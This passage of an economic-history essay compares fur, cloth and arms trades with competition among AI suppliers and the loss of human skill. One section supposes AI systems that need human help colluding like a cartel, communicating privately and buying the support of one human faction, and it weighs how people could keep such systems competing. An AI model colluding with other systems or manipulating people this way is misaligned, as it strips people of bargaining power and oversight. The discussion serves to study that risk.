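Some of this increase came from Europe, where the fashion for beaver hats was driving up the price of pelts. The timing suggests that competition mattered too. Pelts sold in London for about 5 to 5.5 shillings until 1722 and mostly for 7 to 9 shillings over the next two decades, yet the company went on paying Native traders about the same until the French arrived. Carlos and Lewis (1993), in *Indians, the Beaver, and the Bay*, found that fur prices were more stable at Churchill, a post farther north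 where the company had no French rivals.

Native traders had some power even before the French came, because they could refuse to buy. Hatchets with small flaws shattered in extreme cold, so people turned them down even after travelling hundreds of miles to the post. In 1739 York Factory's chief, James Isham, sent London a list of nineteen goods that his customers disliked, including twine of uneven thickness and rings too wide for most women's fingers. The directors had already raised what they paid gunsmiths, hoping for better guns. They needed these customers because nobody else in the region could supply furs.

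Competition changed how the company treated complaints. The company now paid more for furs and could less afford to stock unpopular goods. By the middle of the century the directors were blaming burst guns on careless users, and in 1762 they complained of the Indians' "fickle disposition". The customers could ignore these criticisms because they could take their furs to the French.

Native traders' purchases at York Factory do not suggest desperation. In 1740 they spent 44 percent of their fur income there on producer goods, mostly guns, powder and shot. They spent 9 percent on household goods such as kettles and blankets, 24 percent on tobacco and alcohol, and 23 percent on other luxuries, especially cloth. Alcohol was a small part of the trade. Carlos and Lewis put that year's total at 458 gallons in one account and 494 in another, enough for at most about ten two-ounce drinks per adult.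 As fur prices rose, the traders spent a growing share of their income on luxuries.

The fur trade was also a small part of the Native economy. Carlos and Lewis estimate that hunting for food, gathering and other traditional work still took at least 75 to 80 percent of Native labour. Native people could therefore probably have managed fairly well without the trade, although guns and kettles had changed how they got and cooked their food, and some of these goods had probably become necessities.

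Competition continued after French rule in Canada ended in 1763. Montreal merchants took over the French trade, and some of them formed the North West Company, which competed with the Hudson's Bay Company until the two merged in 1821. The merged company held a monopsony in the northern trade until the late 1840s, when trappers to the south began to compete seriously with it. Carlos and Lewis's price index ends in 1770, so it cannot show how much the merger cost the people who sold furs.

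### How higher prices depleted the beaver

Higher prices also encouraged more hunting. Nobody counted beavers in the eighteenth century, so Carlos and Lewis simulated the population with a standard growth model. Without hunting, a population of *X* animals grows by *aX* − *bX*² a year, where *a* and *b* are constants, and hunters can take that number each year without reducing the population. Growth is low when there are few animals to breed or the land is nearly full, and highest when the population is half the maximum the land can support.

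The simulated stocks stayed near this best level until the 1730s, then fell to about half of it, or a quarter of the maximum. In the model, a population that small adds only three-quarters as many animals each year as one at the best level, so hunters have to take a quarter fewer to keep it steady.

The trade figures support the simulation. Fort Albany received an average of nearly 23,000 beaver skins a year in 1748 and 1749 but only 3,600 in 1770. York Factory's average fell from 34,300 in 1740–43 to 15,500 in the 1760s. Some of the missing skins must have gone to the French, which weakens these figures as evidence. At Churchill, however, where the French did not compete, Carlos and Lewis found a declining stock but no overhunting.

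Harvests grew when fur prices rose, and hunters spent some of their income on luxuries. Both facts count against the argument, made by some historians, that hunters took fewer animals at higher prices because they wanted only a fixed quantity of European goods. Custom also made restraint less rewarding. Outsiders were not supposed to take furs for trade from another group's territory, but they could kill beaver there for food. This rule protected people from starvation, but a hunter who spared an animal might lose it to someone else.

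The decline in beaver offset much of the gain from competition. York Factory received about 31,000 beaver skins a year for most of the 1730s, when the price index stood near 70, and about 18,000 a year in the 1750s. Even at the index's peak of 115, 18,000 skins would have bought about 5 percent fewer goods than 31,000 did at 70. These figures exclude whatever the hunters sold to the French, so their total income may still have risen, but by much less than the price did.

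### The Choctaw between empires

The Choctaw, who lived mainly in what is now Mississippi, could trade military help as well as deerskins. They became skilled at play-off, making rival outside powers bid against each other for their trade or alliance. France colonised Louisiana in 1699 and gave them guns, cloth and other presents to keep them as allies. English traders arrived in 1729. That year a chief named Patlaco told a French official that a French trader gave only twenty bullets for a deerskin, while the English gave twice as many (Van Hoak, *The Poor Red Man and the Great Father*).

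Choctaw leaders called the French their "father", which the French took as a promise of obedience. In Choctaw families, however, the mother's brother was responsible for the children. A father had no authority over them but owed them affection and generosity. By the time the French understood that they had accepted a duty to give presents without gaining any right to command, they needed Choctaw allies too much to change the arrangement.

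Having two suppliers may also have divided the Choctaw. Pro-French and pro-English factions fought a civil war between 1746 and 1750. *In Time of Iron-Age* (Sparacio, 2018) traces the war to a French officer's abuse of the wife of Red Shoe, a war chief whose relatives were obliged to avenge her, whereas earlier historians treated it as an extension of a European war. If Sparacio is right, imperial rivalry gave each side a source of help but did not start the war. The factions made peace in 1750 on terms that allowed them to shun European traders without giving up European goods, and the Choctaw resumed playing the French and English off against each other.

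In 1763 France withdrew from North America. The British officer Robert Farmar told the Choctaw that they would now receive presents only if they deserved them, and that they must stop running "from one nation to another". In a 1765 speech published by History Matters, the elderly Choctaw leader Alibamon Mingo told the British that they would have to be as generous as the French if they wanted his people's affection. He also said that nobody had consulted him about the transfer of land.

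Senior British officials held to the new terms for about a decade. The Choctaw could still put some pressure on them, because warriors who received no presents often robbed British traders or refused to pay their debts. Spain, which had taken over Louisiana, had also begun dealing with the Choctaw by 1764. Papsdorf (2017), in *From Power to Profit*, argues that neither Britain nor Spain had enough soldiers to control the land it claimed, so the Choctaw and their Chickasaw neighbours could keep collecting valuable payments from both in return for mostly nominal alliances.

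The American Revolution restored full competition. Britain needed allies again, and Spain spent far more on gifts. In 1779 a chief named Red Topknott told the British that "whoever gives us the most will be the most Regarded". He addressed them as brothers, which implied equality. After Britain's defeat, Spain and the United States competed in the same way while they disputed their border.

Spain and the United States settled their border dispute in the Treaty of San Lorenzo in 1795. By 1801 the American government was tying what it paid the Choctaw to cessions of land, partly to clear their debts to traders. As Spanish influence in the region faded, the Choctaw had no other power to turn to. In 1830 the United States forced them to accept a treaty of removal to the west.

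### Were the Choctaw dependent?

Historians disagree about what the Choctaw had lost by then besides a second buyer. In *The Roots of Dependency*, White (1983) argues that the market and the liquor trade destabilised Choctaw society. The Choctaw relied too heavily on selling deerskins, depleted the deer, and were destitute before removal. Miller (1984) explains in a review that White calls a society dependent when it needs an outside system for its basic subsistence and has almost no control over that system, not merely when it accepts government aid.

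White's evidence includes speeches from 1772 in which Choctaw chiefs described themselves to the British as poor, ignorant and helpless. White interpreted this as a new tone of submission. Van Hoak read nearly all the known Choctaw diplomatic speeches and found similar language long before and after 1772. Choctaws told the English that they were "very poor" in 1751, when France and Britain were competing for them, and told the Americans the same in 1792, when Spain was the Americans' rival.

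Van Hoak argues that a plea of poverty reminded a "father" of his duty to give, and often carried a veiled threat. In 1765, for example, Nassuba Mingo told the British that he could not keep his warriors in order without presents. On this reading, the chiefs were bargaining in a way that flattered the other side.

This convincingly answers White's use of the speeches, but it does not settle whether the Choctaw were poor. If chiefs pleaded poverty in good times and bad, their speeches are evidence of neither poverty nor prosperity. White also drew on archaeological and ecological evidence, which a study of rhetoric cannot refute. In *Untangling the Roots of Dependency* (1999), Van Hoak argues more broadly that the Choctaw adapted to the market, kept some economic independence and took their own measures against liquor.

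Van Hoak's account of the Choctaw matches the fall from 75 to 60 in the worked example, because they lost a rival bidder. White's account matches the fall to 45, because they had also lost much of their ability to provide for themselves. Both historians agree that losing the rival mattered. White describes a loss of diplomatic leverage after the French left, and Van Hoak says the Choctaw lost their political and military leverage over the Americans as Spain's influence declined.

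### Competition among AI suppliers

People who use AI are usually buyers, so the corresponding danger for them is having only one seller. They were far from that in 2026. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the four highest-ranked models on a widely used index on 1 September were closed (their makers had not published the weights), but the next four were open-weight. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes competition for customers as spreading beyond an "OpenAI-Anthropic duopoly".

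Rival AI companies have affected prices much as La Vérendrye did. In June 2026, *Soaring AI Costs Push Enterprise Buyers to Cheaper Chinese Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) and *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* (Morales, 2026) both reported that rising bills were leading firms to try Chinese models. On 30 July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model it had announced five weeks earlier, by 80 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) points out that Luna would have lost to the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's chart of quality against cost at its old price. Lower running costs may explain part of the cut, just as London prices explain part of the increase at Hudson Bay.

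Competition has not led every AI supplier to offer better terms. Anthropic is strict about discounts once business customers have used up what they bought, which has given OpenAI an opening to be more flexible, according to The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending*. A cheap rival can also become more expensive. Mozilla reports that DeepSeek raised its list prices in August, with output prices rising to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level.

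The value of open-weight models as a fallback depends on how far they lag behind closed ones. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, put the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind.

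These figures cover only public models, so the gap with companies' internal models may be larger. The gap also varies by task. In October, Epoch AI found open-weight models six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, where a government might least want to accept a weaker model. For most office work, a model three or four months behind is a very good fallback.

When the French left, they took their goods with them, but downloaded open-weight models would stay if the rival withdrew and would lose value only gradually, as closed models improved. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind closed models when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind 29 days later, because closed models had already passed its score and no better open model had appeared. If nobody published a better one, the lag would grow by a day every day and reach about fifteen months after another year.

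This could happen through government action as well as business decisions. Mozilla notes that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. It also reports that seven of the ten models with the most traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, were open-weight models built in China. Much of the competition therefore depends on a few Chinese companies continuing to publish their models and on other governments continuing to allow their use.

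Some customers can switch AI suppliers more easily than others. In August DeepSeek overtook Google, which had led weekly requests on OpenRouter for 51 weeks. But people choose OpenRouter partly because it makes switching simple, so its users are not typical. In Mozilla's survey of developers, half used both open and closed models, which suggests that many could shift at least some of their work. Open models were 12 percentage points less likely than closed ones to be used in a finished product or service. Developers complained most often about computing costs, security and compliance, and maintenance. Only 17 percent said the models did not perform well enough.

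Such costs reduce what a rival's offer is worth. If taking up the offer of 70 in the worked example would cost 20, the fallback is worth only 50, and the weaker side gets 65 instead of 75. A firm that keeps a second model tested and approved for its own systems pays part of that cost in advance and gets better terms from its main supplier, even if it never switches.

Apparent rivals may also share owners. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic while selling AI models of their own, and Microsoft has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. An investor with stakes in two competitors gains less from a price war between them, and two models that run in the same company's data centres could become unavailable at the same time. The price cuts of 2026 suggest that these ties have not yet stopped suppliers from competing, but buyers assessing their alternatives still have reason to count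 independent owners and data centres as well as brands.

Workers also need rival buyers, because an employer usually has to pay more if another employer wants the same person. If most employers replaced the same kind of work with AI at about the same time, workers would lose that competition for their labor, even without a merger or a treaty.

### Whether AI systems would compete for people

In Thompson's model, a rival AI protects people because they will turn to it if the first system takes too much. The historical rivals provided this protection only while they competed. France gave up its North American territory in a peace treaty, Spain and the United States agreed on a border, and the two fur companies merged. Native sellers and allies had no say in these settlements, which ended the competition that had brought them higher prices or presents. AI systems that had to make concessions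 to win human help would have a similar reason to make a deal with each other.

It is uncertain whether AI systems could agree not to compete with each other. Copies of one model would probably have much the same aims, so a person who moved from one copy to another would not be moving to a real rival, even if different companies ran them. Systems from different developers might have conflicting aims but still find it easier to agree than empires did, since they could exchange proposals very quickly and perhaps inspect each other's software before trusting a promise. But each could gain by secretly offering people slightly better terms than it had agreed with the others, which is how cartels (groups of sellers that agree not to compete) often break down. Secret offers would be harder to detect among fifty systems than between two.

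Competition, like the other protections in Thompson's model, would help only if the systems needed something from people, as Britain and Spain needed Choctaw warriors. If they did, people could improve their position by keeping several systems with different origins in use and making it hard for those systems to communicate privately. People would also have to stay united. A system seeking human support would not need everyone's, and rewarding one faction well might take fewer resources than offering good terms to all.

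## Cheap imports and the loss of local skills

Once Spain stopped competing for the Choctaw, their position depended on what they could still provide for themselves. Trade can wear that ability away even when every purchase is a good one:

1. *Import.* A better or cheaper foreign product arrives, and buyers switch to it.
2. *Exit.* Local makers earn less, and some of them leave the trade.
3. *End of training.* Young people see no living in the trade, so they don't learn it.
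4. *Costly return.* The last skilled makers retire or die. Anyone who wants to revive the trade now has to pay for teachers, tools and years of practice.

Suppose local weavers can make a length of cloth for 12 shillings and an importer sells it for 8. While the weavers are working, the importer can't charge more than 12 without losing its customers. If the weavers have gone, and reviving their trade would add 6 shillings to the price of each length, the importer can charge up to 18. Customers who still pay 8 can't see that this limit has risen. The higher limit may never affect them, because an importer with many competitors can't raise its price towards it.

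### What happened to Indian cloth

In the early eighteenth century, India sold cotton cloth to much of Asia, Africa and Europe. By the mid-nineteenth century, it had lost its export markets and was buying much of its own cloth from Britain. Historians call this India's deindustrialisation. The best-known figures are the economic historian Paul Bairoch's estimates of countries' shares of world manufacturing, including handicrafts, in *International Industrialization Levels from 1750 to 1980* (1982).

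| Year | India's share (%) | Britain's share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 24.5 | 1.9 |
| 1800 | 19.7 | 4.3 |
| 1830 | 17.6 | 9.5 |
| 1860 | 8.6 | 19.9 |
| 1880 | 2.8 | 22.9 |
| 1900 | 1.7 | 18.5 |

A country's share also falls when other countries grow. Bairoch estimates that world manufacturing output more than quadrupled between 1750 and 1900, so India's share would have dropped to about 6 percent even if its workshops had produced as much as before. By his estimates, they produced about 70 percent less. These figures are rough because nobody was measuring Indian manufacturing in 1750.

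David Clingingsmith and Jeffrey Williamson, in *Deindustrialization in 18th and 19th Century India* (2008), split the decline into two periods with different causes. From about 1760 to 1810, they argue, it began with poor harvests, brought on by war, heavier taxation and more frequent drought after the Mughal Empire broke up. Grain became more expensive, and because weavers spent much of their income on food, their money wages had to rise. Indian cloth therefore lost the cheap labour that had helped it sell abroad. From about 1810 to 1860 the main cause was British factories, which drove down the price of cloth and yarn around the world.

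Their evidence is mostly relative prices going back to 1765. Prices can show when weavers came under pressure and suggest why, but not how many jobs each cause destroyed. If the dates are right, Indian textiles were in decline for half a century before British cloth reached India in large amounts, so cheap imports explain only the later part of the decline.

The imports did less damage to weaving than the older histories claimed. The historian Tirthankar Roy argues in *The Crafts and Capitalism* that skilled hand weaving survived on a large scale. Hai (2022) charts Roy's estimates of handloom output in South Asia, which fell from about 1,270 million square yards to 646 million over roughly the nineteenth century. The loss was severe, but about half of the output remained after decades of competition from machines.

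Hand spinning fared much worse. Spinning machines saved far more labour than power looms did, and women in a great many Indian households lost the income they had earned from making yarn. Machine-spun yarn helped weavers by lowering the cost of their main material. They kept their skill but came to rely on other people's mills for yarn.

Indian consumers gained. Roy (2012), in *Consumption of cotton cloth in India, 1795-1940*, estimates that average use of cotton cloth rose even as production declined. With many of its spinners gone, India had less local competition to limit what importers could charge. But Lancashire had hundreds of competing mills, so no British seller could exploit this, and the price of cloth kept falling.

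It also matters whether trade or technology ended the old jobs. Nagar (2024), in *Essays in the Economic History of India*, built a model of the economy to separate the two. In the simulations, technology appears to be the main driver of employment. Spinners would have lost their work to a machine in Bombay much as they lost it to one in Manchester, but only a mill in Bombay would have added to India's fallback.

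### Trying to bring a craft back

Mohandas Gandhi's campaign for homespun cloth illustrates the last step of the sequence. In his autobiography, *The Story of My Experiments with Truth*, he recalls that when his community in Gujarat took up weaving after 1915, none of its members knew how. They found a weaver to teach them, but he kept part of his craft to himself. A spinning wheel was even harder to find. After a long search, his colleague Gangabehn Majmudar discovered that people in Vijapur had kept their old wheels in the loft. They were ready to spin again if someone would supply prepared cotton and buy the yarn.

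People in Vijapur still knew how to spin yarn by hand after the market for it had disappeared. Reviving the skill was much easier than reinventing it would have been, but hand-spun yarn still cost more than mill yarn, so the movement had to ask Indians to buy the cloth on principle.

Businessmen in Bombay opened steam-powered cotton mills from the 1850s, using imported machines, and by the late 1930s imports supplied only a small part of India's cloth. By then handloom weavers competed mainly with Bombay's mills. Roy's *Useful & Reliable* describes contact with Europe as a source of both competition and technical knowledge for India, though the knowledge left large areas untouched. A society that has lost an old craft can therefore regain its independence by learning the new method, if it has access to the machines and enough capital to buy them.

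### Tariffs that governments could not raise

A government can protect a local industry by taxing imports. With a tax on imported cloth, for example, people pay more now to keep local weavers at work. Several governments in the nineteenth century had given up the power to make that choice, or had never had it.

The Ottoman Empire gave up control of its tariffs by treaty in 1838, when Sultan Mahmud II wanted British support against Muhammad Ali, his rebellious governor in Egypt. The commercial treaty let British merchants buy and sell throughout the empire and abolished the state monopolies, an important source of Muhammad Ali's revenue. It fixed the duties on British trade at 5 percent for imports and 12 percent for exports. Ottoman merchants still paid an 8 percent duty when they moved goods between provinces, so they sometimes paid more tax than their foreign competitors.

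The market had little protection even before the treaty. Under older agreements the basic import duty was only 3 percent, and British yarn was already coming in. With the treaty, the sultan lost the freedom to respond later. His successors needed the consent of the European powers to raise the import duty, which reached 8 percent in the 1860s and 11 percent in 1907.

Under pressure from Lancashire, the colonial government in India abolished the import duty on cotton goods in 1882. When it needed revenue in the 1890s, it brought the duty back and taxed cloth from Indian mills at the same rate, 3.5 percent, so that the duty would not protect them. Nagar dates the end of free trade to the 1920s. Britain, by contrast, had protected its own wool and silk makers in 1721 by banning the use of most printed cotton cloth.

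The freedom to set tariffs was probably neither necessary nor sufficient for industry to grow. Japan industrialised without it, while treaties held its tariffs at about 5 percent. But a country without that freedom could not deliberately pay to preserve a skilled trade.

### Selling raw materials and buying manufactures

A country that stops making cloth usually sells something else, often cotton, grain or minerals. In 1950 the economists Raúl Prebisch and Hans Singer separately argued that this trade becomes less favorable to the country over time, because the prices of raw materials tend to fall relative to those of manufactured goods. They gave two main reasons. People spend a smaller share of their income on food and basic materials as they grow richer. And when production becomes more efficient, unions and large firms in industrial countries keep the gain as higher wages and profits,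 whereas competing farmers and miners pass it on to buyers as lower prices.

Prebisch relied on British trade figures, in which the relative price of raw materials fell by about a third between the late 1870s and the late 1940s. Later researchers assembled better data:

- Enzo Grilli and Maw Cheng Yang (1988) followed 24 commodities from 1900 to 1986 and found an average fall of about 0.5 percent a year against manufactures. Over the whole period, that adds up to roughly a third.
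- David Harvey and colleagues (2010) traced 25 commodities over as much as four centuries. Eleven had a long-run downward trend. The other fourteen had no clear trend, and none rose.
- David Jacks (2019) adjusted prices for general inflation instead of comparing them with manufactures, and found a modest rise in commodity prices since 1950.

The claim is therefore true of some commodities but weak as a general law. Measurement probably exaggerates the trend, because machines improve a great deal over a century while copper hardly changes, and part of a machine's higher price pays for the improvement. In the first half of the nineteenth century, when much of the deindustrialisation happened, manufactures were actually getting cheaper relative to raw materials. This benefited countries that exported raw materials, but it also drew their workers out of industry. During the American Civil War,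 the price of raw cotton in Liverpool rose almost fivefold, and many Indian weavers permanently gave up weaving to grow it.

Countries that sell minerals or routine data work and buy AI get much of the gain from that trade as long as AI suppliers compete on price. If AI suppliers stopped competing while mineral sellers continued to, the terms of trade could turn against these countries in the way Prebisch and Singer described.

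### What experiments have found about skill

Researchers can test AI's effect on skill directly by taking the AI away and measuring how well people do without it. The most widely reported result comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of the 795 earlier examinations and in 22.4 percent of the 648 later ones.

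Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so such a quick decline is surprising. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review of the study, Zhou (2025) warns that the patients in the two periods differed and that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking. The drop remained after adjustment for the recorded differences, but there may have been unrecorded ones. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review that looked for direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians, found only this study.

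A larger Norwegian trial has since suggested the opposite. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the doctors used similar software. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (any such growth) of at least 5 millimetres.

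| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better while they had the software. After adjustment for differences between patients, they were neither better nor worse afterwards than at the start. A modest loss is still possible, since the data are compatible with anything from a 21 percent fall to a 34 percent rise in their odds of finding a polyp. Improvement from ordinary practice over nearly two years could also have hidden some harm, and three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Still, the 31 percent fall in odds in the Polish study is outside the range for either Norwegian group, although the two studies counted slightly different things. The experienced Norwegians got no measurable help from the software, so they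 may never have come to rely on it.

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a smaller retrospective study of six doctors, found that those who had trained with AI later did better colonoscopies without it. With so few doctors, differences in talent could explain the result. The colonoscopy evidence as a whole doesn't establish that experts forget their skills after using AI.

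The evidence is stronger for people who are learning something new. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 mostly junior software engineers 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a programming library they had never used. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

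Screen recordings showed that four engineers left all the coding to the assistant, and they averaged 39 percent on the quiz. Seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65 percent, about the same as the group without AI. Because the engineers chose their own approach, the more curious ones may have asked better questions. The quiz also came minutes after the tasks, so it is weak evidence of what anyone would know a year later.

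Some of the decline in such experiments may come from reduced effort rather than lost skill. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people online a series of fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that already had the answers, and then removed it without warning for the last three. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57 percent of those three and the others solved 74 percent. But the researchers had screened out weak participants using problems that the AI group could solve with help, so more weak participants stayed in that group. A second experiment, with 585 people, corrected this, and the gap shrank to 71 against 77 percent. The gap was concentrated among those who had asked for answers rather than hints. People are unlikely to forget fractions after ten or fifteen minutes of using AI,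 but they may be less willing to try when they have just lost an easy method and, as in these experiments, earn nothing extra for correct answers.

### When AI helps people learn

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite among 211 American undergraduates. The students had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Those allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test they took without it immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. The essays they wrote without AI a week later were also better. Students most often used AI to ask for explanations. Those who had it write for them handed in better first essays, but that advantage had disappeared by the second essay.

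Both groups spent the same time learning on average, which may explain much of the disagreement with other results. AI can increase how much a student learns per hour and also reduce the hours spent learning. Contractor and Reyes measured the first effect. Outside a laboratory, students can stop when they have the answer. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) tracked millions of answers on a commercial mathematics platform and found that after ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the problems it could solve and did worse on supervised tests of the same material.

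The design of an AI tool can also change how it affects learning. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave about a thousand Turkish high-school students mathematics practice with or without GPT-4. According to Fan (2026) in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, ordinary access raised practice scores by 48 percent but lowered later exam scores by 17 percent. A version that offered hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127 percent and did not detectably lower exam scores.

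Prior knowledge seems to affect how much professionals learn from AI. Contractor and Reyes describe a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers, but not that of junior ones. A senior lawyer can compare a draft with years of earlier cases and notice what is new in it. The result suggests that the people who most need to learn from AI at work may be the least able to, which is a problem for employers.

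### When nobody enters the trade

These experiments all measure effects on people who are already learning or practising a skill. A society can also lose a skill if it stops training new people, even if none of the current learners or practitioners forget anything.

A profession with 40-year careers and equal numbers at every stage would lose half its members if it took no recruits for twenty years. The average experience of those who remained would rise from 20 years to 30, so their work might look better than before. By the time the shortage was obvious, the youngest practitioner would have been working for two decades, and anyone who started training then would need years to become useful.

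No single employer has much reason to prevent this. Training a beginner costs money, and the beginner can leave for a competitor, so each firm would rather hire someone another firm has trained. Firms hired beginners anyway because they did useful work while they learned, but AI that does the simple tasks removes that reason. Fan cites early studies that found falling junior recruitment at firms adopting AI. This decline is the second step of the sequence and perhaps the third, but hiring also varies with interest rates and demand, and fewer junior jobs at some firms do not yet mean that a profession has stopped replacing its skilled workers. Fan concludes that nobody has shown AI to be eroding skill across a population, because the large datasets record how people use AI but do not measure their ability to work without it.

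Carvalho thinks the decline could feed on itself, and describes four ways in which it might:

- *Investment.* DeepMind's AlphaCode performed like a median entrant in programming contests, and its 2023 successor beat 85 percent of them. A teenager who hears this has less reason to learn to code. If many make the same choice, the same program might beat 95 percent of the next generation without having improved.
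- *Transfer.* Practice at one task builds ability at others. An economist who has never struggled through proofs may be bad at supervising technical work, which then becomes another task to hand to AI.
- *Peers.* People learn from those around them, so when some stop acquiring a skill, the others learn less too.
- *Role models.* Where many adults lose their jobs, the young see fewer examples of patience and steady work.

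In each case, lower human skill makes using AI more attractive, which lowers skill further. Carvalho has evidence for several links in this loop, such as the influence of classmates and neighbours, but none for the whole loop. Skill collapses only if each round of loss is at least as large as the one before. If an initial loss of 10 percent causes a further loss of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent and so on, the total approaches 20 percent. Nobody has measured how the size of the loss changes from round to round in any profession.

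The argument about investment also depends on people learning mainly to outperform machines. Computers have beaten the best chess players since 1997, and people still learn chess, often from computers. But hardly anyone plays chess for a living. Indian women gave up spinning when it stopped paying, and Carvalho's prediction is most plausible for skills that people learn only to earn a wage.

### Recorded knowledge and artificial teachers

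Much of the craft knowledge that disappeared with hand industries was never recorded. Modern professions have textbooks, recorded lectures, published code and written procedures, which would make a lost skill easier to revive, though they leave out much of what an experienced surgeon or engineer knows from practice. Hospitals and power companies would also need the skill within hours of losing an AI system, and training a surgeon takes years even with excellent materials.

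The larger difference is that AI can teach its users. Buyers of Lancashire cloth could not learn to spin from it, and British law restricted the emigration of skilled workers until 1824 and the export of much textile machinery until 1843. By contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI both offer modes designed to help users learn instead of just giving them answers. Customers who use these modes may end up better able to manage without AI than they were before they adopted it.

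But they have to choose to do so, which often means finishing later, and a firm that pays for finished work may not give its staff the time. If a supplier cut off access, staff would need the lessons but would also lose any tutor that runs on the supplier's servers. An open-weight model on a hospital's own computers could still help to retrain staff.

When AI systems act on their own, people most need the skills to check the systems' work. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the two groups differed most on questions about finding errors in code. If people could learn to find such errors only from the system that makes them, they would have to rely on that system to judge whether it can be trusted.

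## The arms trade and technology that no group could refuse

Indians who bought Lancashire cloth could have kept wearing local cloth at a higher price. A community whose neighbours bought muskets had less choice, because without muskets it could lose its land or its freedom. Rivalry among buyers can make a whole region depend on an imported technology, even if the sellers don't plan it and compete fiercely with one another.

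### Why both groups buy

Suppose two neighbouring groups each have goods worth 10, and muskets cost 3. A group with muskets can take goods worth 5 from a neighbour without them. The neighbour loses 8, because raids also destroy crops and lives. If both have muskets, neither can take anything. Each pair below gives the first group's result, then the second's.

| | Second group buys no muskets | Second group buys muskets |
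|---|---|---|
| First group buys no muskets | 10, 10 | 2, 12 |
| First group buys muskets | 12, 2 | 7, 7 |

If the second group has no muskets, the first gets 12 by buying them and 10 by going without. If the second group has them, the first gets 7 by buying and 2 by going without. Buying is better either way, so both buy. Each ends up with 7 instead of the 10 it would have had if neither had bought, and neither is safer than before. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

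If a group cannot agree on a price with the trader, it is left with 10 while its neighbour is unarmed, but only 2 once the neighbour has muskets. The trader did nothing to cause the drop. If the price then rose to 7, both groups would still pay it, because paying would leave each with 3 instead of 2.

Neither group, however, would have bought first at a price of 7, because that would have left it with 10 − 7 + 5 = 8. An arms race can continue at prices too high to have started it. An agreement to give up muskets would also be easier to keep at that price, because neither side would gain by breaking it. Better defences could have the same effect. If walls cut the raider's gain from 5 to 2, buying first at the original price would leave a group with 9.

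### Guns and captives in West Africa

The Catholic Church once prohibited the sale of guns to non-Christians. Dutch traders, who were Protestants, sold them in West Africa anyway, the English followed, and the Portuguese joined in for fear of losing business. In the early 1680s England's Royal African Company shipped about 2,600 firearms a year to Africa. Estimates for all European traders a century later range from 200,000 to 400,000 a year. There is no evidence that West Africans made guns in this period, and European traders mostly wanted enslaved people in return for them.

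The gun-slave hypothesis holds that imported guns and gunpowder helped the Atlantic slave trade to grow. The economic historian Whatley (2017), in *The gun-slave hypothesis and the 18th century British slave trade*, separates four versions of it:

- *Guns as payment.* People who sold captives preferred guns and powder to other goods.
- *Guns as tools.* Firearms made it easier to capture people and march them to the coast. In 1730 the head of the Dutch trading posts on the Gold Coast wrote that European guns had "caused terrible wars" there.
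- *Captives as a by-product.* African rulers wanted guns for wars they had their own reasons to fight, and sold the prisoners. A king of Asante, in what is now Ghana, insisted that he did not make war "to catch slaves in the Bush, like a thief".
- *A cycle.* Guns produced captives, captives paid for more guns, and neighbours had to join in or become victims.

Only the gun-slave cycle resembles the payoff table. The economists Gemery and Hogendorn described it in 1974 as "raid or be raided": a state without muskets could not defend itself, and to get them it had to export something, usually slaves. Futa Jallon, an inland state in the highlands of present-day Guinea, seems to have faced this choice. In 1794 it still had few guns, while nearly all of the neighbouring Susu, who had better access to the coast, had them. Futa Jallon's leaders were willing to sell many slaves to arm themselves.

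To test the four versions, Whatley combined British customs records with records of the captives that British ships took from Africa each year between 1699 and 1807. He tracked gunpowder because no annual figures for guns exist. Powder also spoiled quickly in the humid climate, so each year's imports are a rough guide to how much people could shoot that year.

Gunpowder imports and slave exports both grew, with a correlation of 0.80, but two growing series are often correlated even if neither affects the other. Whatley therefore estimated the usual long-run relationship between gunpowder, captives and total cargo, and looked at what happened after one of them deviated from it. The timing helps show which role powder played, since extra powder would buy more captives in the same year if it served only as payment, but would bring more to the coast later if it helped raiders.

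He found some support for each link in the cycle:

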